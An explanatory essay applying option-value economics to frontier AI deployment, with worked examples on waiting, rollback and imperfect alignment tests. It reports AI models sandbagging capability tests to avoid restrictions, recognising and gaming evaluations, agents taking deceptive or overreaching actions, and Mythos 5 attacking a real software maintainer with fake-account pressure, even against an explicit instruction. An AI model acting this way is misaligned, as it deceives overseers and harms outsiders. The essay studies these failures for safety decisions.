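# Valuing reversibility and fallback options in frontier AI deployment decisions

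## The decisions and what makes them hard to undo

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. A company that builds one has to decide when to deploy it, who may use it, how to withdraw it if something goes wrong, and how much computing capacity to pay for before anyone knows what the model will be like. Governments face related choices when they permit, restrict or buy such models. Some of these steps are irreversible, meaning that they can't be undone, or can be undone only with losses large enough to affect the decision. Economists began developing a theory of irreversible choices in the 1960s and 1970s, mostly for decisions about dams and wild land. Its main result is that when an act is irreversible and useful information is on the way, being able to decide later has a value that can be large enough to change the decision.

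### The life of a frontier model

Developers usually take the following steps in this order, though they overlap some and skip others.

Developing a model begins with a compute commitment, a binding promise to buy, build or rent chips, data centres or electricity. These commitments are expensive because training needs so much hardware. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence, the first phase of training alone occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. A developer can walk away before it signs, but after that it may recover only part of the price if it tries to resell or sublet the capacity.

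Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer can halt a training run or delete the result, losing money and time but leaving the outside world mostly unchanged. The two main exceptions are that thieves may copy the weights and that tests can affect outsiders. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes AI agents (models that act through software tools) acting against real people and organisations during a routine cybersecurity test.

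Deployment often starts inside the company. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) describes developers that increasingly use highly capable models to automate their own AI research, with limited outside oversight. The company can switch such a model off at once, but removing the model's contributions, such as code or training data for its successor, is much harder. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) makes the related point that current internal deployment decisions determine future external capabilities.

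The developer may next give limited access to selected customers. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes an example from August 2026, when Anthropic offered its Mythos 5 model by invitation only, for defensive security work, while a sibling model with added safeguards was generally available. The developer can end each customer's access and knows whom to warn, but customers keep whatever they have learned or built.

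With public access, anyone can use the model through an app or an interface that connects other companies' software to it. The weights stay on servers the developer controls, so the developer can still fix a fault for everyone at once. But the developer cannot retract outputs users have already received, and competitors can train their own models to imitate those outputs. This method, called distillation, works even when the original weights are secret.

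Some developers go further and publish the weights for download. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call this step one-directional in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, because a developer who keeps a model closed can still release its weights later, but can't take them back after release.

A developer can withdraw a model after any of these forms of deployment. In a rollback, the developer withdraws a deployed model or returns users to an earlier version. This requires a fallback, which is the model, service or procedure that takes over. Withdrawal is easy to undo as long as the developer keeps the weights. It ends access to the model through the developer's own service but does not reverse what the model has already done.

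A developer does not have to go all the way along this path. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists gradual, gated and hosted release among the available strategies, and notes that different levels of risk may call for different strategies. But the developer has to judge the level of risk before it has seen the model in wide use.

### Misalignment, and why a developer may not know of it

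Misalignment is a model's pursuit of goals its developers and users did not intend. Training adjusts a model's weights until its outputs score well. Because developers do not write the goals directly, they have to infer them from the model's behaviour.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two ways a model can end up pursuing the wrong goal. In goal misspecification, the goal given to the model only imperfectly matches what its developer or user intended. In one experiment, AI systems trained on people's ratings of their answers became better at persuading the raters, but their answers were right no more often than before. In goal misgeneralisation, the model draws the wrong general lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

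While the coin stayed in the same place, observers could not tell whether the agent was pursuing the coin or the location. A developer faces the same problem with a frontier model, because good behaviour in tests is compatible with more than one set of goals. The developer also cannot assume that the model will behave in use as it does in tests. AISI calls it evaluation awareness when a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour as a result. In some experiments reviewed in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models scored lower than usual on capability tests when researchers told them that high scores would trigger restrictions on their deployment.

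In an assessment of serious misbehaviour by its own models, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It considers the design of representative alignment tests an open research problem. At release, then, a developer can at best estimate the probability that its model is misaligned. It may not even have an estimate it could defend, a condition known as deep uncertainty. The developer may learn more from further testing, research and cautious use, which is the reason to consider waiting.

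### Money, copies and harm

"Irreversible" covers at least three different things in these decisions.

Some decisions are hard to undo because the spender cannot recover the money. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, a manual on appraising projects and policies, gives the example of equipment with only one use, such as a fishing fleet, which its owner can do little with if the fish disappear. A compute commitment is partly like this, though chips have more uses than fishing boats. The loss is painful but limited to what the spender has spent or promised.

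A decision can also be hard to undo because the developer loses control over copies or knowledge. Nobody can recall published weights or a training method that a rival has learned. This loss does no damage in itself, and the published model may turn out to be entirely benign, but the developer has given up the ability to respond if the model proves harmful.

Some harm cannot be repaired, such as a death or the destruction of records that nobody had copied. A court can order compensation, but that does not restore what was lost. A model can cause such harm without ever leaving the company's servers, for instance by damaging a hospital's systems.

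The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A cancellation clause in a contract limits the money at stake but does nothing about copies of the model. A quick shutdown procedure limits further harm from a hosted model but not from a downloaded one.

Each of the three is also a matter of degree. The OECD observes that a forest cleared for farming may grow back and look much like the old one but have different ecological features. In AI, a published model may matter less once stronger ones are freely available, although copies of it remain.

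Acting and waiting can also both have irreversible effects. In the OECD's example of climate policy, waiting avoids spending on emission controls that might prove unnecessary, but it allows warming that is also hard to undo. Similarly, if a withheld AI model would have helped researchers find a drug, some patients may die during the delay, and that harm is as permanent as any the model might cause. Deciding whether to release a model therefore requires comparing the size and probability of what is at stake with each option, not just noting that release is irreversible.

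### Expected value, discounting and net present value

The classic example in this literature is a dam in a wild valley, and invented figures are enough to show the method.

Suppose a dam costs 100 million to build and will produce electricity worth 160 million. Flooding the valley causes a loss of 10 million if the valley is ordinary, or 90 million if it contains the only spawning ground of a valuable fish. Nobody knows which is true, and the two are equally likely. Building the dam yields a net gain of 50 million in the first case (160 − 100 − 10) and a net loss of 30 million in the second (160 − 100 − 90).

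The expected value of a choice is the sum of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For building now it is

0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (−30) = 10 million.

The electricity arrives over decades, and economists discount later amounts, meaning they count them for less than present ones. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* sets a rate of 3.5% a year after inflation for shorter-term British public projects, so 100 pounds due in ten years counts as about 71 pounds today. The 160 million is already discounted to the date of construction. Net present value (NPV) is the expected benefits minus the expected costs of acting now rather than never, with later amounts discounted. The dam's NPV is 10 million, and the usual rule is to build when the NPV is positive.

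That rule compares building now with never building. It leaves out building later. Suppose biologists can survey the valley and will know within ten years whether the fish is there, and suppose the other figures stay the same. The owners can wait for the survey, build if the valley is ordinary, and leave it alone if the fish is there. A gain of 50 million in ten years is worth about 35.4 million today, so waiting has an expected value of

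0.5 × 35.4 + 0.5 × 0 = 17.7 million.

Waiting is worth 7.7 million more than building now, even though building now passes the usual test. The entire gain comes from not building the dam if it would be a mistake. Without a survey, the owners would learn nothing in ten years, and waiting would only shrink the 10 million to 7.1 million. If they could drain the reservoir, restore the valley and get all their money back, they should build at once, since they would keep 50 million half the time and lose nothing otherwise, for an average of 25 million. Waiting is better here because the owners are uncertain, expect to learn more, and cannot undo the dam.

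This example is based on a real dispute over Hells Canyon on the Snake River, where two groups of utilities and the US Department of the Interior competed in the 1960s to dam the same stretch. As the economist Spencer Banzhaf recounts, the Supreme Court sent the case back to the licensing commission in 1967, partly because the record contained little on whether "deferral of construction would be more in the public interest than immediate construction". That same year, the economist John Krutilla pointed out that, of the two choices, only preservation leaves the other possible later.

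Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972), in *The Economics of Environmental Preservation*, then compared the value of damming the canyon with the value of leaving it wild. The dam's benefits came to 2.9 million dollars a year on the conventional method, against roughly 900,000 dollars in the first year for fishing and hunting in the wild canyon. However, they expected the dam's advantage to shrink as other sources of power became cheaper, and demand for wilderness to grow. With a discount rate of 9% and their middle assumptions, a first-year preservation benefit of about 80,000 dollars was enough to justify leaving the canyon wild, and their estimate was about eleven times that.

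The result depends on growth rates that Fisher and colleagues took as given, and nobody in their model learns anything by waiting, so it does not measure the value of waiting. They concluded that a project with such trends should go ahead immediately, if at all. They corrected the costs and benefits in the NPV but still compared only going ahead now with never going ahead. According to *Mining and Quasi-Option Value* (Costello and Kolstad, 2015), even analyses that allowed for uncertainty left out a cost of taking an irreversible action. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave the name quasi-option value to the gain from being able to use new information later if the irreversible action is postponed.

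### Whose gains and losses

An NPV also depends on who is counting. Suppose a private company owns the dam and pays nothing for damage to the valley. Suppose too that half of the 90 million loss, if the fish is there, would fall on fishers in a neighbouring country. The same dam and the same survey then lead to different choices (figures in millions):

| Whose gains and losses count | Build now | Wait for the survey | Better choice |
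|---|---|---|---|
| The company's | 60 | 42.5 | Build now |
| Its own country's | 32.5 | 23.0 | Build now |
| Everyone's | 10 | 17.7 | Wait |

The company would build the dam regardless of what the biologists found, so their findings have no value to it. They have no value to the government either, because the dam leaves its own residents 15 million better off even if the fish are in the valley. Information has value only to someone who might act on it, which here means someone who counts the effects on foreign fishers.

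A developer that releases an AI model gains revenue and market position but bears only part of any harm to outsiders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists economic incentives, strategic pressures and the expectation of a lasting advantage from early adoption among the forces that shape deployment. A government considers more people's interests, but usually only those within its own country. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British guide to appraising public spending, defines a proposal's social value as its value to UK residents. Harm from AI can cross borders, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of published model weights as a matter of shared international interest. No institution decides on behalf of humanity, so humanity is a decision-maker only in the sense that one can ask which choice would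 be best if everyone's gains and losses counted.

A recommendation to wait or to release is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whose benefits and harms it covers. A government that ignores people abroad will give too little weight to both the good a model does for foreign patients and the harm it does in other countries.

For each of the three decisions, the decision-maker must judge when it is rational to wait or to pay for an exit. Waiting reduces revenue and delays whatever good the model would do. An exit, such as a working fallback or a right to cancel a data-centre contract, costs money in advance and may never be used. Whether either is worthwhile depends on how likely the model is to be misaligned, how much the decision-maker will learn and how soon, and how much of the damage it could still prevent by then.

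## How the value of waiting is calculated

In the dam example, the owners gained 7.7 million by waiting ten years for the survey. That figure combines a gain from knowing more with a loss from getting the electricity later. Economists began to separate the two effects in 1974 and were still arguing about the right definitions thirty years later.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about a project's environmental costs can lower its net benefits, in which case an efficient policy will usually restrict the project to some degree. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace an uncertain quantity with its average will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are risk-neutral, meaning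 that they care only about the average outcome. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, worked out how the gain from keeping options open relates to the ordinary value of information.

Economists who study companies reached a similar result by another route. The standard account is Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) retells their simplest example, in which a firm can build a factory that will make one widget per period forever. The price of widgets will either rise or fall next period and then stay where it is. If the firm waits one period, it can see the new price before deciding whether the factory is worth building. Dixit and Pindyck compared the opportunity to build to a call option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to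 buy a share at a fixed price. A real option is the same kind of right to take a practical step, such as building a factory.

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, put both approaches into a single two-period model simple enough to work through by hand.

### The running case

Suppose a developer has trained a frontier model that is misaligned with probability 0.1. The developer can deploy it in period one, or wait and decide again in period two. Deployment is irreversible, so a model deployed in period one stays in use in period two. If the model is aligned, deployment yields 20 in period one and 80 in period two. If it is misaligned, deployment at either date causes a net loss of 500. Never deploying the model yields nothing.

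These figures, including the 0.1, are invented. All amounts are discounted to the present and include everyone's gains and losses, not just the developer's.

Traeger's model compares acting now with three ways of not acting now. The decision-maker may expect to learn the truth before choosing again, may expect to choose again without having learned anything, or may treat the choice as now or never. In the running case they have these values:

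| What the developer does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Deploys now | 0.9 × (20 + 80) − 0.1 × 500 = 40 |
| Waits and learns the truth before period two | 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 0 = 72 |
| Waits and learns nothing | 0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 500 = 22 |
| Never deploys | 0 |

The NPV is 40 − 0 = 40, so a developer using the conventional test would deploy at once. But waiting is worth 72 if the developer learns in the meantime whether the model is aligned, because it then deploys only an aligned model. It gives up the 20 from period one and avoids any chance of losing 500.

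The 72 and the 22 differ only in the order of two operations. A developer that learns the truth picks the better action in each case and then takes the average:

0.9 × max(80, 0) + 0.1 × max(−500, 0) = 72.

A developer that learns nothing has to take the average first and then pick one action for both cases:

max(0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 500, 0) = 22.

Choosing separately in each case can't be worse on average than making one choice for all of them, since the developer could still make the same choice every time. This is an instance of Jensen's inequality, and it is why information never lowers the value of waiting if it takes no money, time or other resources to get.

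### Quasi-option value and simple option value

Quasi-option value, the gain from being able to use new information later, is 72 − 22 = 50 here. Simple option value, Traeger's name for the gain from being able to act later rather than never when no new information arrives, is 22 − 0 = 22.

The decision rule follows in a few lines. Write A for the value of acting now, L for waiting with learning, P for postponing without learning, and N for never acting. A developer that expects to learn should act now only if A is greater than L. Subtracting N from both sides gives

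A − N > L − N.

The left side is the NPV. The right side can be split by subtracting P and adding it back:

L − N = (L − P) + (P − N) = quasi-option value + simple option value.

So the developer should act now only if the NPV exceeds the sum of quasi-option value and simple option value. In the running case, the NPV is 40 and the sum is 50 + 22 = 72, so the developer should wait.

Suppose an aligned model would yield 40 in period one instead of 20. The NPV of deploying today rises to 58, but waiting is still worth 72, so waiting is better. The 72 is the sum of the quasi-option value, 50, and the simple option value, 22. The simple option value is easy to forget, and a developer that left it out would compare 58 with 50 and deploy by mistake. Turning down deployment today does not lose the whole NPV, because the chance to deploy later is worth 22 even if no news arrives.

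Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe quasi-option value as a kind of tax that would correct a planner who forgets about learning. Such a planner compares 40 from deploying now with 22 from waiting, and deploys. A charge of 50 on immediate deployment would reduce the 40 to −10, and the planner would correctly wait. They also accept a critic's point that quasi-option value is a result of a properly structured analysis, not a number to estimate separately and put in. Anyone who can calculate the 50 must already know that waiting is worth 72 when learning is included, and could compare 72 with 40 directly.

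I think of the breakdown as useful mainly for explaining a decision.

Fifty of the 72 depends on learning the truth, so a developer that doubts its tests will reveal much should not count on that 50. Traeger likewise recommends quasi-option value and simple option value for showing the trade-offs, and Dixit and Pindyck's measure when the aim is only to reach a decision.

Fisher and Hanemann also applied the calculation to a partly hypothetical case in *Option Value* (1989). A wild relative of corn, found in a remote part of the Mexican state of Jalisco, might help breeders produce a perennial crop. They assumed that preserving its habitat had a 25% chance of yielding any benefit, compared with 90% for developing the land. Although the expected future benefits were about $3.1 billion for development and only $0.76 billion for preservation, the option value was $328 million. Development was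 worthwhile only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount.

### Are the two option values the same?

Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the difference between the best the decision-maker can do when it may wait and learn, and the best it can do when it must choose now or never:

max(A, L) − max(A, N) = max(40, 72) − max(40, 0) = 32.

Fisher, who had written the 1974 paper with Arrow, argued in 1997 that Dixit and Pindyck's option value was formally equivalent to quasi-option value. He substituted the benefits of developing land into their formulas, cancelled the terms that seemed to match, and got the expression for quasi-option value. If he was right, environmental economists could use results from the much larger literature on investment and financial options. A journal published the argument in 2000.

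Mensink and Requate (2005) replied with a note titled *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*. The running case shows the difference. Waiting is worth 72 with learning. Quasi-option value is 72 minus the 22 that waiting is worth without learning, or 50, while Dixit and Pindyck's value is 72 minus the 40 that the developer could have had by deploying at once, or 32. Mensink and Requate split Dixit and Pindyck's value into quasi-option value and a "pure postponement value", which is the effect of delay when nobody learns anything. Here that effect is 22 − 40 = −18, and 50 − 18 = 32.

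Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, responded to the note before its publication and found something missing on both sides. Fisher had overlooked the case in which a decision-maker who expects no news would act at once. Mensink and Requate had overlooked the case in which it would hold off anyway, where the two values can coincide. Changing only the probability of misalignment in the running case produces both situations:

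| Probability of misalignment | NPV | Quasi-option value | Simple option value | Dixit-Pindyck value | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 82 | 15 | 62.6 | 0 | Deploy now |
| 10% | 40 | 50 | 22 | 32 | Wait |
| 20% | −20 | 64 | 0 | 64 | Wait |

At 20%, a developer that expected to learn nothing would never deploy, and both option values are 64. At 10% they differ.

The dispute matters in practice because the two values have different decision rules. Dixit and Pindyck's value already has the NPV subtracted, so the developer should wait whenever it is positive. Someone who mistook it for quasi-option value might compare it with the NPV, see that the NPV of 40 is more than 32, and deploy even though waiting is better.

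The two numbers also measure the value of information in different situations. A developer that is free to deploy now can get 40 without the information and 72 with it, so it should pay at most 32 to learn the truth before period two. If a regulator had already forbidden deployment in period one, the developer could get only 22 without the information, so the same information would be worth 50 to it.

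### Why only bad news matters

Ben Bernanke's 1980 working paper *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* gives a simpler rule for this choice: an investor should commit to an irreversible project only if the cost of delay exceeds the expected loss from committing, which is the probability that the commitment will prove to be a mistake multiplied by the expected size of the mistake.

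In the running case, delay loses the developer 20 if the model is aligned, so the expected loss from waiting is 0.9 × 20 = 18. Deploying now is a mistake with probability 0.1 and loses 500 in that case, so its expected loss is 0.1 × 500 = 50. The developer should wait, because the expected loss from waiting is lower, again by 32.

The 80 that an aligned model yields in period two does not affect this comparison. If it were 800, the NPV would be 688 and waiting would be worth 720, so the difference would still be 32. A larger benefit in period two is no reason to hurry, because the developer collects it either way. Bernanke concluded that NPV is an unreliable guide to irreversible commitments, because an investor may do best to defer a project with an arbitrarily large NPV. The decision depends on how much of the benefit the developer loses by waiting. If the extra 720 came in period one instead,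 waiting would still be worth only 72, and the developer should deploy at once.

Economists now call this result the bad news principle, a name that Maoz traces to the 1983 published version of Bernanke's paper. Waiting is valuable because the developer might learn something that would have made it regret deploying. Good news doesn't add to the value of waiting, because a developer that had already deployed would not regret it.

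Even bad news has no value unless it would change the decision. Suppose an aligned model will yield either 60 or 100 in period two, with an average of 80, and the developer could find out which in advance. The developer would deploy in either case, so finding out early is worth nothing for this decision.

Bernanke used an urn of marbles to show that the value of waiting depends on how much evidence an investor already has. The investor's estimate is the share of marbles of one colour, and each new observation adds a marble. In period two the developer should deploy only if the probability of misalignment is below about 14%, the point at which 80 × (1 − p) equals 500 × p. Suppose the developer's 10% estimate comes from ten comparable models, one of which was misaligned. If an eleventh is also misaligned, the estimate rises to 2 in 11, or 18%, and the developer would not deploy. But if the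 10% came from a hundred models, ten of them misaligned, one more would raise it only to 11%, and the developer would deploy anyway. The NPV is 40 in both cases, but one more observation could be worth waiting for only in the first.

Even great uncertainty is therefore a reason to wait only if something will reduce it soon. Otherwise, Bernanke's investor ignores it when deciding on timing. The running case favors waiting because it assumes the developer learns the whole truth after one period, which real tests can't guarantee.

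### A positive option value is not always a reason to wait

At a misalignment probability of 3%, quasi-option value is still 15, but the developer should deploy now because the NPV is 82, while waiting is worth 77.6. Waiting would avoid an expected loss of 15 but give up an expected gain of 19.4 from period one. With the other figures unchanged, waiting is better only if the misalignment probability is above about 3.8%. At the original 10%, waiting is better only if misalignment would cause a loss of more than 180.

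Discounting can have the same effect. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and pays either 4 or nothing, with equal probability. Learning which it will be always has some value to someone who waits. But waiting is better than starting at once only if a payoff keeps more than two-thirds of its value when delayed by one period.

Arrow and Fisher had made this point in 1974. In a passage that Fisher and Hanemann quote, they wrote that irreversibility reduces a project's benefits, "which are then balanced against costs in the usual way", so it does not rule the project out.

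The calculation also assumes that the developer will learn the truth whether or not it deploys. Fisher and Hanemann contrast this with oil off the coast of California, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. If the only way to learn is to start, the prospect of learning strengthens the case for starting, at least on a small scale. They thought such cases were less common in conservation, where biologists can study a plant without anyone clearing its habitat. It is less clear which case applies to AI models, because researchers can study a model before release, but some faults may appear only in use.

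### When the choice is one of degree

So far, the developer could only choose whether to deploy in each period. Many real decisions are about amounts, such as how many customers to admit or how much to spend. For these decisions, *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) gives a condition under which the prospect of better information should lead to a smaller first step, but that condition does not always hold.

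*Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) restates the condition in terms of how much the value of the future changes when the first step gets slightly larger. This change depends on what the decision-maker believes after the news arrives. Better information spreads those beliefs out, moving them closer to certainty in one direction or the other. If this spreading lowers the average future value added by a slightly larger step, the decision-maker should take a smaller step now, and if it raises that average, a larger one. Mathematically, the slope of the value function is concave in the probabilities in the first case and convex in the second.

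The prospect of learning can favour a larger irreversible step. Suppose a hypothetical town has to make a reservoir last for two summers. The reservoir holds either 60 or 100 units of water, with equal probability, and running dry would be a disaster. If the town will never find out which it is, it can safely plan on only 60, so it does best to use 30 each summer. If it will find out between the summers, it will have more water to use in the second summer, on average, so it should use more in the first. If each doubling of a summer's supply is worth the same to the town, the best amount to use in the first summer is about 35.5 units.

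Epstein also studied a firm that must choose its machinery before it knows the price of its product, but can hire workers afterwards. If workers can easily replace machines, a firm that expects to learn the price should buy fewer machines. If workers and machines are more productive together, it should buy more, because the machines let it take advantage of a high price. Similarly, an AI developer that expects to discover which failures matter might benefit from building a larger incident-response team now, since the team would make that knowledge more useful.

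Economists disagree about how often the prospect of learning favours keeping options open. Narain and colleagues argue that it does so much more widely than Epstein and later writers suggested. They define keeping options open as moving towards whichever first choice leaves the most freedom later, which need not be the smallest one. They regard the genuine exceptions as special cases that are probably unimportant in practice. Gollier and Treich (2012) are less confident, finding in *Option Value and Precaution* that a general prescription of precaution on these grounds has "a weak economic basis", because other effects interfere, such as people's wish to save more for an uncertain future.

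None of this weakens the original result for all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to publish a model's weights. But a developer choosing a scale has to work out how its first step affects what it can do later, and can't assume that a smaller first step is better.

### When caution is irreversible too

Precautions can also be irreversible, as in the earlier climate policy example. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, examined the resulting conflict for pollution that builds up over time. A society that expects to learn more may want to emit less now, but also to spend less on control equipment that may prove unnecessary.

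Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, describes two opposing biases in conventional cost-benefit analysis. Ignoring a policy's sunk (unrecoverable) cost makes early action look too attractive, while ignoring the permanence of the damage makes it look not attractive enough. Pindyck also summarises an earlier model by Kolstad, in which faster learning lowers initial emissions if none of the policy's cost is sunk, but can raise or lower them if some of it is.

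Safety spending on an AI model can have the same problem. Suppose the developer in the running case could pay 30 for a containment system that would prevent all the harm from a misaligned model, so that using such a model would bring neither a gain nor a loss. Deploying now with the system would be worth 0.9 × 100 − 30 = 60. Deploying now without it is worth 40, so the system passes its own NPV test. But there is a 90% chance that the model is aligned and the money is wasted. Waiting to learn whether the model is aligned is worth 72 and doesn't require the system. Buying the system and deploying at once would be better only if the system cost less than 18.

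Permanent harm from delay has the opposite effect. The running case already counts the 20 that an aligned model would have yielded in period one. Suppose that holding back an aligned model also caused other lasting harm, such as the deaths of patients it would have helped to treat. Waiting would remain the better choice only if that additional harm were less than about 35.6, since waiting was ahead by 32 and 0.9 × 35.6 is roughly 32.

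## What tests and time can reveal about misalignment

In the running case, waiting was worth 72 because the developer learned the whole truth before period two. Real developers learn less, and they sometimes learn it too late.

### Where the evidence comes from

A developer testing a model before release can choose the situations, repeat them and stop at any time, but those situations may not resemble the ones the model encounters later.

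Ordinary use can reveal failures that are too rare for tests to find reliably. If a failure occurs once in a million tasks, testers would have to run about three million tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, whereas a popular model does that many in normal use. In the running case, however, deployment is irreversible. Unless the developer can learn from a limited release first, what it learns from use will come too late to avoid the loss of 500 and can only help with the next model.

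Research can make any model easier to judge, for instance by showing how to read a model's goals from its internal workings. The developer may benefit just by waiting while others do this research, but nobody can promise such a result by a particular date.

### What an imperfect test is worth

Suppose the developer in the running case can test its model between the two periods. The test flags 60% of misaligned models, but also 10% of aligned ones.

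Out of 1,000 such models, 900 would be aligned, of which 810 would pass and 90 would fail. Of the 100 misaligned models, 40 would pass and 60 would fail. Bayes's rule, which gives the probability of a cause once its effect is known, does the same calculation with probabilities. After a pass, the probability of misalignment is

(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.04 / 0.85 ≈ 4.7%.

After a fail, it is

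(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.06 / 0.15 = 40%.

The developer should deploy in period two only if this probability is below about 14%, so it deploys after a pass and not after a fail. Deploying after a pass is worth 0.953 × 80 − 0.047 × 500, or about 52.7. Deploying after a fail would be worth 0.6 × 80 − 0.4 × 500 = −152, so the developer holds the model back and gets nothing. The value of waiting is therefore

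0.85 × 52.7 + 0.15 × 0 = 44.8.

That is still better than deploying now, which is worth 40, but only by 4.8, compared with 32 under perfect information. Quasi-option value has fallen from 50 to 44.8 − 22 = 22.8.

For a developer that acts on the result, the value of waiting simplifies to

72 × (1 − false alarm rate) − 50 × (1 − detection rate).

With a false alarm rate of 10%, this equals 40 when the test detects 50.4% of misaligned models. A developer whose test detects a smaller share should deploy now.

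| Misaligned models caught | Probability of misalignment after a pass | After a fail | Value of waiting | Quasi-option value | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 22 | 0 | Deploy now |
| 30% | 8.0% | 25% | 29.8 | 7.8 | Deploy now |
| 50.4% | 5.8% | 36% | 40 | 18 | Equal |
| 60% | 4.7% | 40% | 44.8 | 22.8 | Wait |
| 100% | 0% | 53% | 64.8 | 42.8 | Wait |

In the top row, both kinds of model fail the test equally often. Bayes's rule then gives a probability of misalignment of 0.01 / 0.10 = 10% after a fail, the same as before the test, and a pass also leaves it at 10%. The developer would deploy in period two whatever the result, so quasi-option value is zero. It stays at zero until the detection rate reaches 14.4%, because a fail on a weaker test leaves the probability of misalignment below 14% and the developer would deploy anyway.

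If a test catches every misaligned model but wrongly fails one aligned model in ten, waiting is worth 64.8 instead of 72, because the developer holds back those aligned models. False alarms can also make deploying now better than waiting. This happens if the test catches 60% of misaligned models but fails more than one in six aligned ones.

Research that improves the test can make waiting the better choice. Suppose today's test would catch 45% of misaligned models, which makes waiting worth 37.3. If researchers were certain to raise that detection rate to 60% before period two, the developer should wait.

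Repeated tests, which feature in a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, help if the errors in each run are independent. Suppose the developer runs the test twice and holds back any model that fails either time. This rule would catch 84% of misaligned models and hold back 19% of aligned ones, and waiting would be worth 50.3. But if a misaligned model that passes once will always pass, the second run only adds false alarms. Waiting under the same rule is then worth 38.3, less than deploying now.

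### How informative alignment tests are

Developers don't know how often their alignment tests detect misaligned models. To measure this, they would need to run the tests on models already known to be misaligned, much as doctors check a new diagnostic test on patients with a confirmed illness. Researchers can deliberately train models to misbehave, but these may be easier or harder to detect than models that became misaligned by accident.

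METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed how AI agents behave and put little weight on staged demonstrations of misalignment or on benchmarks that score how readily models misbehave. It found that agents given hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or to seem to have completed them. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

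A test also stops being informative when every model gets the same result, such as when a dangerous model and a merely competent one would both get the top score. Developers have used capability benchmarks to argue that a model is too weak to do serious damage, whatever its goals. By early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could complete more than 80% of the tasks in METR's main test suite. METR estimated that the model succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person 12 hours, but the estimate ranged as high as 60 hours. Anthropic had used test scores to rule out a certain level of dangerous capability in earlier models, but Opus 4.6 reached the top of those tests, so the company relied on a survey of 16 of its own researchers instead.

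Evaluation awareness reduces a test's usefulness more, because it affects misaligned models in particular. If a misaligned model behaves well whenever it recognises the running example's test, recognising it only 16% of the time lowers the detection rate from 60% to 50.4%, and waiting is no longer justified. If it recognises the test every time, it always passes, so any model that fails is aligned.

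Models can learn a lot about where they are. In April 2026, AISI put an agent built on open-source software into an isolated test environment. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. In July, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests, so a high score may not show what the testers meant to measure.

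A test that finds no misalignment can also be hard to interpret if the model refuses some of the tasks. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage of research by four frontier models, but two of them often refused the tasks. Those refusals don't show what the models would have done if they had accepted.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), a theoretical paper by Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, shows that an almost perfect test result can be compatible with disaster. In its example, an AI agent controls two railway switches with four possible combined settings, one of which makes two trains crash. The agent could share its designers' values for the other three settings and still rate the crash highest, and a sufficiently powerful agent would then cause the crash. With 20 switches there are about a million settings,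 and disagreement about one of them is enough. The proof assumes that people regard no outcome as perfect, and it shows only that such an agent could pass the test. The paper gives no reason to think that training often produces such agents, so it doesn't estimate how often tests would detect misalignment.

### The October 2026 replay study

Some of the best evidence about what alignment tests measure comes from a model that had already misbehaved. During a cybersecurity exercise in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project maintained by a real person outside the exercise. It also set up fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. AISI, which ran the exercise, then replayed the situation in simulation to find out why the model had done this.

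In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) started the replay from the model's own summary of its work just before the attack. They added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was real and unrelated to the exercise. In some runs they let the model continue its task, and in others they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise. They ran each of ten models 225 times, 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification.

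Given about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it carried on with the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Overall, the ten models continued the attack or prepared to in 42% of runs.

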